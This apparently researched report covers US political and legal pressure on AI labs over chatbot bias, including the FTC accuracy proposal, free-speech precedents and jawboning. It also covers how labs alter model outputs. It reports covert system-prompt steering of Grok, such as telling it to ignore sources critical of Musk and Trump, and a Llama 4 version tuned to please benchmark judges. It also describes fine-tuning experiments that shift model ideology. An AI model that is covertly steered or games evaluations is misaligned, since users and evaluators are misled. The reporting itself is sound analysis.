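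Most real disputes would resemble the vague slogan case. The FTC treats phrases such as "truth-seeking AI companion" as part of a promise made by the whole industry. Sayyed regards much of this language as puffery, meaning boasts the agency normally assumes consumers don't take literally. He would require evidence, such as surveys, that people understood a given company's marketing as the promise the FTC describes. He also points out that the 90 percent figure shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they expect about a model's training.

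The FTC's theory also works much better for facts than for opinions. If the subscriber had asked whether the minimum wage should go up, there would be no accurate answer to compare with the chatbot's reply. Sayyed would limit the policy to things the FTC can check, such as whether a model consulted the sources it was supposed to. My invented instruction would fail that kind of check, but a model that simply sounded warmer about one side's arguments would be much harder to judge.

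Sayyed's most serious complaint is that the proposal is selective. Its examples of improper goals include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts certain refusals and limits meant for cybersecurity, even though those also steer a model away from what the user asked for. The FTC could answer that people expect a chatbot to refuse to help with hacking but don't expect it to edit history. That is plausible, but the agency would need to show it. Civil liberties groups object more broadly on free-speech grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) summed up this objection in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, saying that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

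There is little evidence so far that labs secretly train models to distort facts, as the FTC fears. According to Sayyed, the agency's main evidence is one news report about an employee's remarks. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the agency has not identified a false advertisement or a deceived consumer.

The proposal could also apply to labs that give in to political pressure. Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, lists changing a model's outputs "in response to political or public pressure" among the FTC's examples of possible deception. If an official complained that a chatbot was unfair to the president, and the lab quietly made its answers more flattering, the lab might be violating Section 5. An administration that had asked for the change would be unlikely to bring that case, but a later one could.

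### The argument about Colorado

Colorado, where Democrats control the state government, passed a law in 2024 against "algorithmic discrimination", in which an AI system treats groups of people unfairly in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, a federal court blocked enforcement that month and the legislature replaced the law in May. The new version is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

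The FTC thinks Colorado's new law has many of the old one's problems. A developer may be liable if a customer's use of its product leads to discriminatory results, so it has an incentive to alter the product's outputs until different groups fare more equally. If users expected the most accurate output and the developer did not tell them about the change, the FTC would call that deception. A state can't require a company to violate federal law, so Colorado's law would be "impliedly preempted", or overridden, where the two conflict.

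This argument depends on the unaltered output being the accurate one. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that. Suppose a tool ranks job applicants and tends to put women lower. Correcting the ranking would make it more accurate if the tool learned from past decisions by managers who overlooked qualified women, but somewhat less accurate if the ranking did predict job performance. The answer depends on the tool, so the FTC can't settle it for every product in advance.

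The bigger problem is that the FTC would let companies comply through disclosure. Sayyed argues that a company could adjust its outputs as Colorado requires, tell users it had done so, and comply with both laws. If so, the laws do not conflict. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might reply that laws like Colorado's still obstruct the federal law's purpose, because they lead developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court has ruled on the theory.

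Colorado's law has little to do with how a chatbot discusses elections, but a lab operating there could face opposing pressure from a Democratic state and a Republican administration, each with the power to penalize it.

### Demands for records

The FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register on July 7 and accepted comments until July 31. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. A final statement would not create new legal duties. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. To penalize a lab, the FTC would still have to prove that the lab had deceived consumers.

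An investigation requires much less. The FTC can order companies to file detailed reports about their business without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies that run chatbots, to find out how they protect children. That inquiry was about safety, so it should not count as pressure over political bias. Investigators can also use evidence to determine whether a chatbot harmed a child, but they often can't settle a dispute over political slant that way.

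The proposal connects political slant to a law that the FTC already enforces. Arnold & Porter expects that, if the agency adopts it, any perceived bias in an AI system could become grounds for an inquiry. Investigators would probably want system prompts, instructions to raters, and messages in which employees discussed how the model should handle politics. Missouri's attorney general demanded similar records in 2025 after a chatbot ranking of presidents. A lab could spend months responding even if it eventually showed that it had deceived nobody, as broadcasters did in fairness cases that they won.

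An agency's stated reason for an inquiry may not be its real one. The FCC said it had called in ABC's licenses to investigate discrimination, but a judge found that the network would probably prove retaliation. A safety inquiry into a lab that the president had been attacking could also be retaliation. The inquiry's timing, and whether the agency treated other labs with the same problem the same way, would be better evidence of its purpose than the stated reason.

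### What a new Congress can change

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which will change who issues congressional subpoenas. Jim Jordan will no longer chair the House Judiciary Committee, so his inquiry into alleged censorship by AI companies will probably end or change direction. Democratic chairs could investigate whether the administration has used contracts or the FTC to influence models' answers. They could also pressure the labs, for example over discriminatory answers or false claims about elections, as some Democrats did with social media companies.

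Congress will find it harder to undo the executive orders. A law repealing them would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 1987, even a popular bipartisan bill to save the Fairness Doctrine fell short of two-thirds in the Senate. Democrats might do better by attaching limits to spending bills, which a president has more reason to sign. The Senate can also question and reject nominees to the FTC.

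M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless the budget director extends it. The order it implements has no end date. A later president could keep the contract terms, the document requests and the threat of termination but define bias differently.

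## What courts allow governments to demand of broadcasters and AI companies

A lab that objects to a government demand can go to court, as Anthropic did. Its main protection is the First Amendment, which limits what the government can do about speech. The amendment doesn't limit private companies, so a lab can censor its own model without violating it. The Supreme Court has considered whether the government may demand fair treatment from a radio station, a newspaper and social media platforms. The radio station lost, the newspaper won, and the platforms mostly won. Lawyers still disagree about which of these a chatbot resembles.

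### The radio station that refused a reply

On November 27, 1964, WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a program by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis told listeners that a newspaper had fired the author Fred Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had then worked for a publication with Communist ties. Cook asked the stations that had aired the program for time to reply. Most agreed, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Two Pivotal Court Cases*, but WGCB refused to give him free time. The FCC ruled that the station had to give Cook time to reply whether or not he would pay.

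In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that order without dissent. Justice Byron White reasoned that if 100 people want licenses and there are only 10 frequencies, the government has to turn 90 of them away, and the other 10 have no constitutional right to be chosen. The government could have made several speakers share each frequency by day or by week, so requiring a few minutes for a reply was a modest demand. White also put the audience's right to hear a range of views above the owner's right to control the station. Otherwise, he wrote, owners could practice "unlimited private censorship operating in a medium not open to all".

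The Supreme Court's ruling in *Red Lion* was narrower than its reputation suggests. The justices approved reply time after personal attacks and political editorials, but said that a government ban on a program, or an official view dominating the airwaves, would raise more serious questions. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* notes that the Court did not explicitly uphold the whole Fairness Doctrine, although the Court assumed in a 1984 decision that it had.

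No one had to decide whether Hargis had told the truth, either. A lawyer explained at oral argument that the FCC had treated this question as immaterial, according to the transcript published by the U.S. Supreme Court. Cook was entitled to reply because Hargis had attacked him, so the agency could enforce the rule without taking a side. To enforce an accuracy standard for chatbots, an agency would have to judge whether their answers were true.

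### A newspaper and two state laws on social media

Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court considered a similar duty for newspapers. A Florida law entitled political candidates to a free reply when a newspaper attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, asked the *Miami Herald* to print his replies to critical editorials, and the paper refused. The justices unanimously struck down the law.

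Tornillo's side had argued that a few owners controlled most newspapers and that ordinary people could no longer afford to start one. The Court took the problem seriously but held that the government may not tell editors what to print. It also thought that editors who had to print a reply to every attack might avoid controversy, a prediction it had called speculative when it was made about broadcasters. The opinion did not mention *Red Lion*. The main difference between the two cases is that the government had given WGCB a frequency and denied it to others.

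In 2021 Florida and Texas, both under Republican control, passed laws to stop large social media platforms from discriminating against some users' views. The Texas law prohibited platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that a platform exercises editorial judgment when it selects and ranks other people's posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper does. The majority added that the government may not "decide what counts as the right balance of private expression".

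### Which case a chatbot resembles

The argument that chatbots should be treated like broadcasters is the weakest of the legal arguments, although it explains quite well why people worry about slanted chatbots. A few companies answer questions for more than a billion people, and someone who asks a chatbot about immigration usually gets one answer instead of a page of competing sources. *Red Lion* put listeners' rights ahead of broadcasters', and White wrote that differences between media can justify different rules. But no agency hands out a limited number of chatbot licenses, the Court declined in 1997 to apply the broadcasting standard to the internet, and in *Tornillo* it rejected concentrated ownership as a sufficient reason to make newspapers print replies.

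A chatbot resembles a newspaper in that its answers appear under the company's name. The lab selects training text, writes a behavior policy and trains the model to follow it. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for TechFreedom, treats these choices as editorial control. A duty to include the other side's case would also intrude more on a lab than it did on WGCB, because the station only had to let Cook speak, while a chatbot would have to make the argument itself. But a newspaper editor approves articles before publication, and nobody at a lab reads an answer before the user does. Labs also tend to emphasize the user's role when a model defames someone, as Google did in response to Robby Starbuck's lawsuit.

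*Moody* deals with that problem better, because platforms also write general rules and let software apply them millions of times a day. But the majority did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that only gives users what their past behavior suggests they want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked separately whether a company that lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful is still making its own expressive choice.

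Because of these doubts, a deliberate slant may have more constitutional protection than an accidental one. A lab that instructs its model to favor one party has made the kind of choice that *Moody* protects. If the slant came from raters' habits and nobody at the lab wanted it, the lab has a weaker claim to be expressing anything. Yet the executive order on "woke AI" and the FTC's proposal are both mainly about deliberate slant.

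Barthold also argues that Americans have a right to receive information even from a source that has no rights, which avoids the question of who is speaking. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) in September, he noted that people have a right to read Aristotle, even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. Barthold had by then joined NetChoice, the industry group that brought the *Moody* case, but two panelists from advocacy groups agreed that chatbots raise real speech issues. One of them, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, cautioned that many of the choices developers make are not expressive. For example, a setting that makes the model hold users' attention longer is harder to defend as an opinion than a rule about how to discuss abortion.

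*Moody* seems the closest precedent for a government order to make political answers more balanced, because such an order would directly target the viewpoints in the output. Users' right to receive information strengthens the argument from it. A safety rule that applies regardless of the model's politics would be a different case.

### What judges said about chatbot output in 2025 and 2026

The best-known ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself following conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

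Garcia's lawyers answered that words are speech only if a human means to communicate something by them. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, they relied on a case about Blackie, a cat whose owners said he could talk. An appeals court had refused to consider whether the cat's freedom of speech was at stake, because he was not a person. The case helps rebut the idea that a model has rights, but it does little to answer a lab that claims rights for itself or its users.

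In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*). But she left the question open, saying she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. She also let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive the output, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called the ruling a "punt", which seems right.

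Conway had relied on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*. FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that she was wrong to do so and that an appeals court should settle the question quickly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, argued that a chatbot's output often contains human expression, including the user's own, and that laws can still regulate chatbots if they are tailored to the harm. Conway declined to send the question to the appeals court, and the parties settled in January 2026.

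Later cases have approached the issue from several directions:

- In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths. The decision, reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), concerned overlap with cases in state court, not speech.
- In July xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in photographs. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts about free-speech cases, have little sympathy for the technology but consider the law far too broad.
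- In August a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects social media companies when they block speech but not when they recommend it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which thought the distinction made no sense.
- In October the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University was arguing in federal court that OpenAI could not use free speech as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

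If courts applied the San Jose distinction to chatbots, a model's refusal to discuss an election would be safer for the lab than an answer recommending an article about it. Labs would then have a legal reason to avoid political subjects.

None of these cases is about political balance, so they may be a poor guide to how courts would treat it. A judge deciding whether a company negligently harmed a teenager has good reason not to start by ruling that the chatbot's words are protected. But a broad ruling that model output is not speech would also remove the most obvious objection to a law requiring chatbots to praise the governor. A court could avoid that by holding companies responsible for dangerous design while forbidding the government to choose among political views.

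### When a request becomes a threat

Jawboning usually happens without a law or an order that a court could strike down. Courts have to decide whether an official was only trying to persuade a company, which is allowed, or was trying to coerce it. Three Supreme Court cases set most of the rules.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that a Rhode Island commission had engaged in censorship even though it could not ban a book or punish anyone. The commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating, and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterward to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the listed books.

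*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York under Governor Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat. After a school shooting in 2018, she published guidance letters urging those companies to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association. The NRA also alleged that she had privately told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit continue. They found four questions useful, though no single one decides a case:

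1. What words and tone did the official use?
2. Did the official have power over the company?
3. Did the company take the message as a threat?
4. Did the message refer to bad consequences for refusing?

These questions distinguish fairly well between the letters that two officials sent to AI companies in July 2025. Senator Markey urged the companies to resist the administration but mentioned no penalty. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to companies about the ranking of presidents and had the authority to investigate and sue them, so his letters look much more like coercion. Bailey could answer that enforcing consumer law is his job and that warning a company before suing it is normal. A court would then have to decide whether he had a serious legal claim or wanted more favorable answers about the president.

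Coercion is hard to prove because officials seldom say outright that they will punish a company for its views, and a letter can be both a lawful inquiry and a threat. Companies also have their own reasons for changing a product, so even a change made the day after a letter arrives does not prove that the letter caused it.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users claimed that the government had pressured social media companies into censoring them. Biden administration officials had repeatedly, and sometimes angrily, asked the companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs by six votes to three because they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling* (2026) contrasts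 this with *Vullo*, where the Court was less forgiving of official pressure.

To have standing, each plaintiff had to link a specific platform's decision about their posts to specific officials. The platforms had begun removing similar posts before most of their contacts with officials, and they used their own judgment afterward. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that at least one plaintiff had shown enough to have standing, and that careful officials could now censor people indirectly.

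Two months later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that the administration had "repeatedly pressured" Meta over COVID-19 posts, and that he regretted not speaking out more. He also wrote that the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own. His letter supports both the accusation of government pressure and the main reason the Court gave for dismissing the case.

Chatbot users would have an even harder time than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. A person whose post disappears knows what it said and when it disappeared. If a lab softens its model's answers about a president after a phone call from an official, nobody outside the lab can see the answer a user would otherwise have received. The lab has that evidence and would usually have standing to sue, but it may prefer to keep the official happy. ABC was in a better position to sue the FCC because it had an agency order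 to challenge and a long public record of threats, but it still waited months.

The JAWBONE Act, a bill from Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden, would make such suits easier. It would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, changing or removing generated speech. Even with that right, users might not know that an official had called a provider.

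### Conditions on the models that agencies buy

The government can demand much more when it is the customer. If the Social Security Administration buys a chatbot to answer questions about pensions, it can require the chatbot to describe both parties' plans fairly, just as it could require its own staff to. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which oppose the FTC's proposal on almost every ground in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), accept that the executive order on "woke AI" may well be lawful for models the government buys.

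The agency can generally set conditions only on what it is paying for. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could control how the groups spent its money, but it could not use the money to dictate what positions they took in the rest of their work. By the same reasoning, the agency could not make the pension contract depend on how the lab's public app answers questions about abortion.

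An agency also generally may not drop a contractor to punish it for criticizing the government. That principle was central to Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic, and it protects the company's own public statements whether or not a model's output counts as speech. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, which suggests that judges may defer to officials who give a security reason. The protection is therefore uncertain when the government can plausibly cite one.

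The boundary is harder to see with language models. A lab can often satisfy an agency with a separate system prompt, without changing its public product. If the agency wants a change that requires retraining, the lab may decide that running two models is too expensive and change the answers for everyone. Because the contract never mentioned the public product, a court would probably treat this as the lab's own business decision. The lab would have a better argument if officials knew that retraining was the only practical way to comply and that the lab could not afford to lose federal customers.

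### Whether secret steering is ordinary deception

The FTC's proposal covers products that the government isn't buying, so the First Amendment matters more there. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which usually want the FTC to do more about large technology companies, objected to the proposal in late July 2026. So did the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually wants the FTC to do less and supports the administration's wish to limit state AI laws.

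Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF begin by arguing that post-training depends on people choosing which answers are better. A lab therefore has no unsteered version of its model to return to, and there is no single sense in which a whole model is "accurate". The groups are right, but this proves less than they suggest, because a model shaped by people's choices can still get particular facts wrong.

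Their comparison with newspapers is stronger. If an agency announced that newspapers promise the truth, that readers rely on this promise, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent warning, hardly anyone would call that consumer protection. The FTC itself took a similar view in 2004, when it declined to act on a complaint that Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was false advertising, as Techdirt recounts. The agency's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, explained that it would have had to judge the news coverage itself, which he thought the Constitution left to the public.

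The groups also object to the disclosure that would keep a lab out of trouble. The government can sometimes make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", such as the contents of a product. A statement that a company puts ideology ahead of accuracy is more like a confession, and the company may sincerely believe it is false. The groups are more open to requiring labs to publish their system prompts, because those instructions already exist and can be published without anyone agreeing on how to describe them.

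Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, compare chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court has fully protected as speech since 2011. Games can carry political messages without a label, and buyers can learn about them from reviews. Purnell and Thierer also predict that the FTC would have to compare each lab's stated ideology and source code with its model's outputs, and that later administrations would use this power to advance their own politics.

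The best reply to these objections is that the FTC would be punishing a false promise, not an opinion. The Constitution does not protect false advertising, and BCLP notes that the proposal emphasizes disclosure instead of prohibiting steering outright. The agency has already enforced this principle against companies that publish rankings and reviews. In 2020 it acted against LendEDU, a website that called its rankings of student loans and other financial products objective while selling the top positions. Rankings are editorial judgments too, but LendEDU had lied about how it made them. On this view, a lab does the same thing if it promises complete answers but secretly tells its model to leave out one side's studies.

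The reply works for that kind of case, because the FTC would compare an advertisement with a written instruction and would not need to know whether raising the minimum wage is a good idea. Purnell and Thierer's prediction about source code is therefore too sweeping, and their comparison with games doesn't fit well, since few people buy games to learn about economic research. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that ordinary deception law may apply if a company describes its product one way and secretly designs it to do something else. Free Press (2026), another critic of the proposal, also wants the FTC to pursue verifiably false claims about performance.

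But the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) goes beyond such cases. It treats the whole industry as having made the same promise, although its footnotes quote xAI advertising a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic advertising a model trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". As the three groups point out, these are different promises. If the FTC can't identify the particular promise a lab broke, it has to judge the answers themselves. TechFreedom (2026) argues that the agency's authority covers only commercial speech. That includes an advertisement for a chatbot but not the chatbot's explanation of tax policy, even if the user pays $20 a month for the service.

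The proposal's choice of examples is also a serious legal weakness. The Supreme Court has held since 1992 that even when the government may punish a category of speech, it may not punish only the speech in that category that expresses views it dislikes. For instance, it could ban all libel, but not just libel of the governing party. The FTC's examples of improper ideology come from one side of politics, as the three groups point out. They add that the administration was harsh toward Anthropic but took no action against xAI over several well-known incidents in which Grok's answers had apparently been steered. The Anthropic dispute was mainly about military contracts, so it is imperfect evidence of how the FTC would behave. Still, if the FTC sued a lab over a "woke" model, the lab could use the proposal's text to argue that the agency had singled it out for its views.

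The groups go too far when they call the FTC's proposal a prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before anyone speaks. They rely on *Bantam Books*, in which a Rhode Island commission controlled what people could buy even though it had no power to punish. But the commission named particular books and police checked on the distributor, while the proposal names no particular answer that a lab must remove. A letter like Bailey's, which objected to a specific ranking of presidents, is closer to *Bantam Books*.

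Their argument about how a vague standard affects cautious companies is stronger. The FTC concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". Its theory might well fail in court, but if a lab changed its model to avoid a lawsuit, the agency would not have to defend that theory there.

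## How pressure can change what a model says

A lab that wants to avoid a fight with an official can change its model's political answers at several points. These changes take anywhere from minutes to months, and outsiders can see little of what the lab did.

| What the lab changes | How fast | How precise | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | months, usually with a new model | very low | almost nothing |
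| Examples and ratings in post-training | days to weeks | fair on the subject trained, poor elsewhere | only the answers |
| Behavior policy | a day to publish, longer to affect the model | depends on the training that follows | whatever the lab publishes |
| System prompt | minutes | good for a narrow instruction, poor for a general attitude | whatever the lab publishes or users extract |
| Web sources the model finds | minutes to days | fair | often the pages it cites |
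| Filters and refusals | minutes to weeks | good for names and topics, poor for meaning | the refusal, but not the reason |

The times are approximate because labs rarely describe how they make such changes. A filter is a separate program that checks questions or answers and blocks some of them. A model can also refuse because of its training, and the user usually can't tell whether the filter or the training was responsible.

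### Training text and ratings

Elon Musk and Meta have both blamed text from the internet for models' left-leaning answers. Musk said that Grok had learned from text "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. In June 2025 he asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Training on such replies would make a model less accurate, whether or not it changed the model's political leaning.

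Building a model for conservatives doesn't reliably produce conservative answers. The social media platform Gab says its model Arya follows "conservative principles". In a Washington Post test, Arya still gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Grok also leaned left in that test, and The Decoder suggests that it was trained on much the same text as other chatbots, or even on their answers.

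When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics" and said it wanted to remove this bias. According to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*, Meta also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on such topics, down from 7 percent for an earlier model. Meta had not disclosed what text it trained Llama 4 on, as Gizmodo pointed out, so outsiders could not check its explanation for the lean.

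Experts suspected that Meta was catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). The timing fits, but Meta also had ordinary reasons for the change. Academic studies had found a left lean in language models, and users dislike refusals. (Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck came four months later.)

The gay rights group GLAAD soon complained that Llama 4 had listed conversion therapy among the approaches some people explore, with a note that it was controversial. Gay Sonoma's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025) quotes the answer. Major medical organizations reject conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation, so the answer looks like false balance. But Meta's work on bias may not have caused it, because an earlier Llama might have answered the same way.

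Changing a model through post-training is faster than collecting new text. A lab can write new example answers or tell its raters to mark down answers that favor one side. Labs often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' scores, and use it to score far more answers than people could read. But the reward model can learn a crude shortcut, such as giving a high score to any answer that mentions two sides.

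Even people who test a model may not be testing the version the public gets. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in a popular public ranking after tuning it to please human judges. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the ranking's organizers as saying that Meta should have made this clearer.

### What else moves when a lab retrains a model

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that just two to three dozen training examples can be enough to change a model's politics. It is harder to limit the change to one subject.

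In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One set of answers leaned right, another leaned left, and a third was supposed to be balanced. All the answers kept to economics, used dry academic prose and were factually defensible. The researchers then questioned the retrained models about other subjects and had a language model score how far each answer leaned.

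Training on right-leaning economics answers moved the model to the right on topics such as criminal justice and the environment, while training on left-leaning answers moved it to the left. The right-trained models also became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road. Answers meant to be balanced still left the model to the right of where it started, so a lab can't assume that balanced training material will have no effect.

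Some of the new answers were extreme. The researchers asked the models eight open questions, such as what they thought about Black people. The original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer, but the model trained on right-leaning economics did 28 percent of the time. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model argued that real redistribution of power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Scores on a standard math test barely changed, so a lab that tested only its model's skills would have missed the new answers.

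The researchers also put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt. This moved its economics answers most of the way toward the retrained model's but moved its answers on other subjects much less, so in this experiment prompting targeted economics more precisely than retraining did.

A business could cause such a shift by accident. Training on just 50 pieces of workplace advice moved the model left almost as far as the left-leaning economics answers had. The advice tended to attribute individual problems to unfair systems.

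The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3, and mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training material reduced it, especially for the right-leaning answers. Labs train on far more varied material, so the side effects may be milder. Still, a lab that retrained its model after a complaint about the minimum wage would have good reason to check the model's answers about policing.

The direction of a side effect can also be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways and without a clear lean.

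A lab can sometimes change a model's political answers without retraining it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models with 200,000 invented character descriptions and found that the larger models' answers generally shifted more to match the character. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) changed political answers by adjusting a model's internal activity while it was running. This requires access to the model's internals, and a user would have no way to notice it.

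### Written policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

A behavior policy is the easiest of these to read, but it has no effect until the lab trains or instructs the model to follow it. OpenAI first published its policy, the Model Spec, in May 2024.

In January 2025, OpenAI edited a policy paper to remove a statement that AI models should be "politically unbiased by default". It said it was only streamlining the paper and pointed to its separate Model Spec, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). The following month, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to say that the model should not "avoid or censor topics" in a way that could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, described the revision as possibly a response to political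 pressure.

That remains a suspicion, because OpenAI had made objectivity a goal before President Trump returned to office, and many users had complained about preachy answers. But a company worried about accusations of censorship would probably have written much the same sentence.

The revised rules also leave a good deal to judgment. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists one rule that the model should assume an objective point of view and another that it should present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. These rules can coexist, because a user may want an objective summary one day and a one-sided speech the next. Deciding which facts belong in the summary is harder, and TechRadar doubted that anyone could separate "important context" from controversy.

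OpenAI uses test prompts to check how well its models follow its Model Spec. In February 2025 it reported a significant improvement since the previous May. It credited most of this to better training, but said changes to the Spec might explain some of it. A lab can raise its score by changing the rules as well as by improving the model.

Anthropic made its political rules more detailed in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's system prompt included instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view well enough that its supporters would accept the description. The company also trained Claude not to imply that one ideology is superior.

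In January 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its main behavior policy, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank possible responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). In April, Anthropic said in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that the constitution calls for treating different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor, and that the company rewards Claude in training for responses that do this.

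The November rules came four months after Trump's order on "woke AI", while Anthropic was selling to the government. It is reasonable to suspect some political influence, but there is no public evidence that an official asked for the changes. A few months later, Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demands despite serious consequences, so it did not always do what the administration wanted.

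### Grok's system prompt in 2025

On December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance warned that the people building AI would push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objected that Vance seemed to make an exception for Musk, the one owner already caught doing it. Musk's company xAI does offer the best-documented case, because the public has seen several of the instructions it gave Grok:

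- In February 2025, the prompt told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users found this by asking Grok to show its reasoning. An xAI engineer confirmed the change, blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI, and said the company had reversed it.
- In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim, in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change that told Grok how to respond on a political topic. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.
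- Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company removed the second instruction that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

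Before the Hitler posts, users had noticed a more ordinary shift to the right in Grok's answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok said electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

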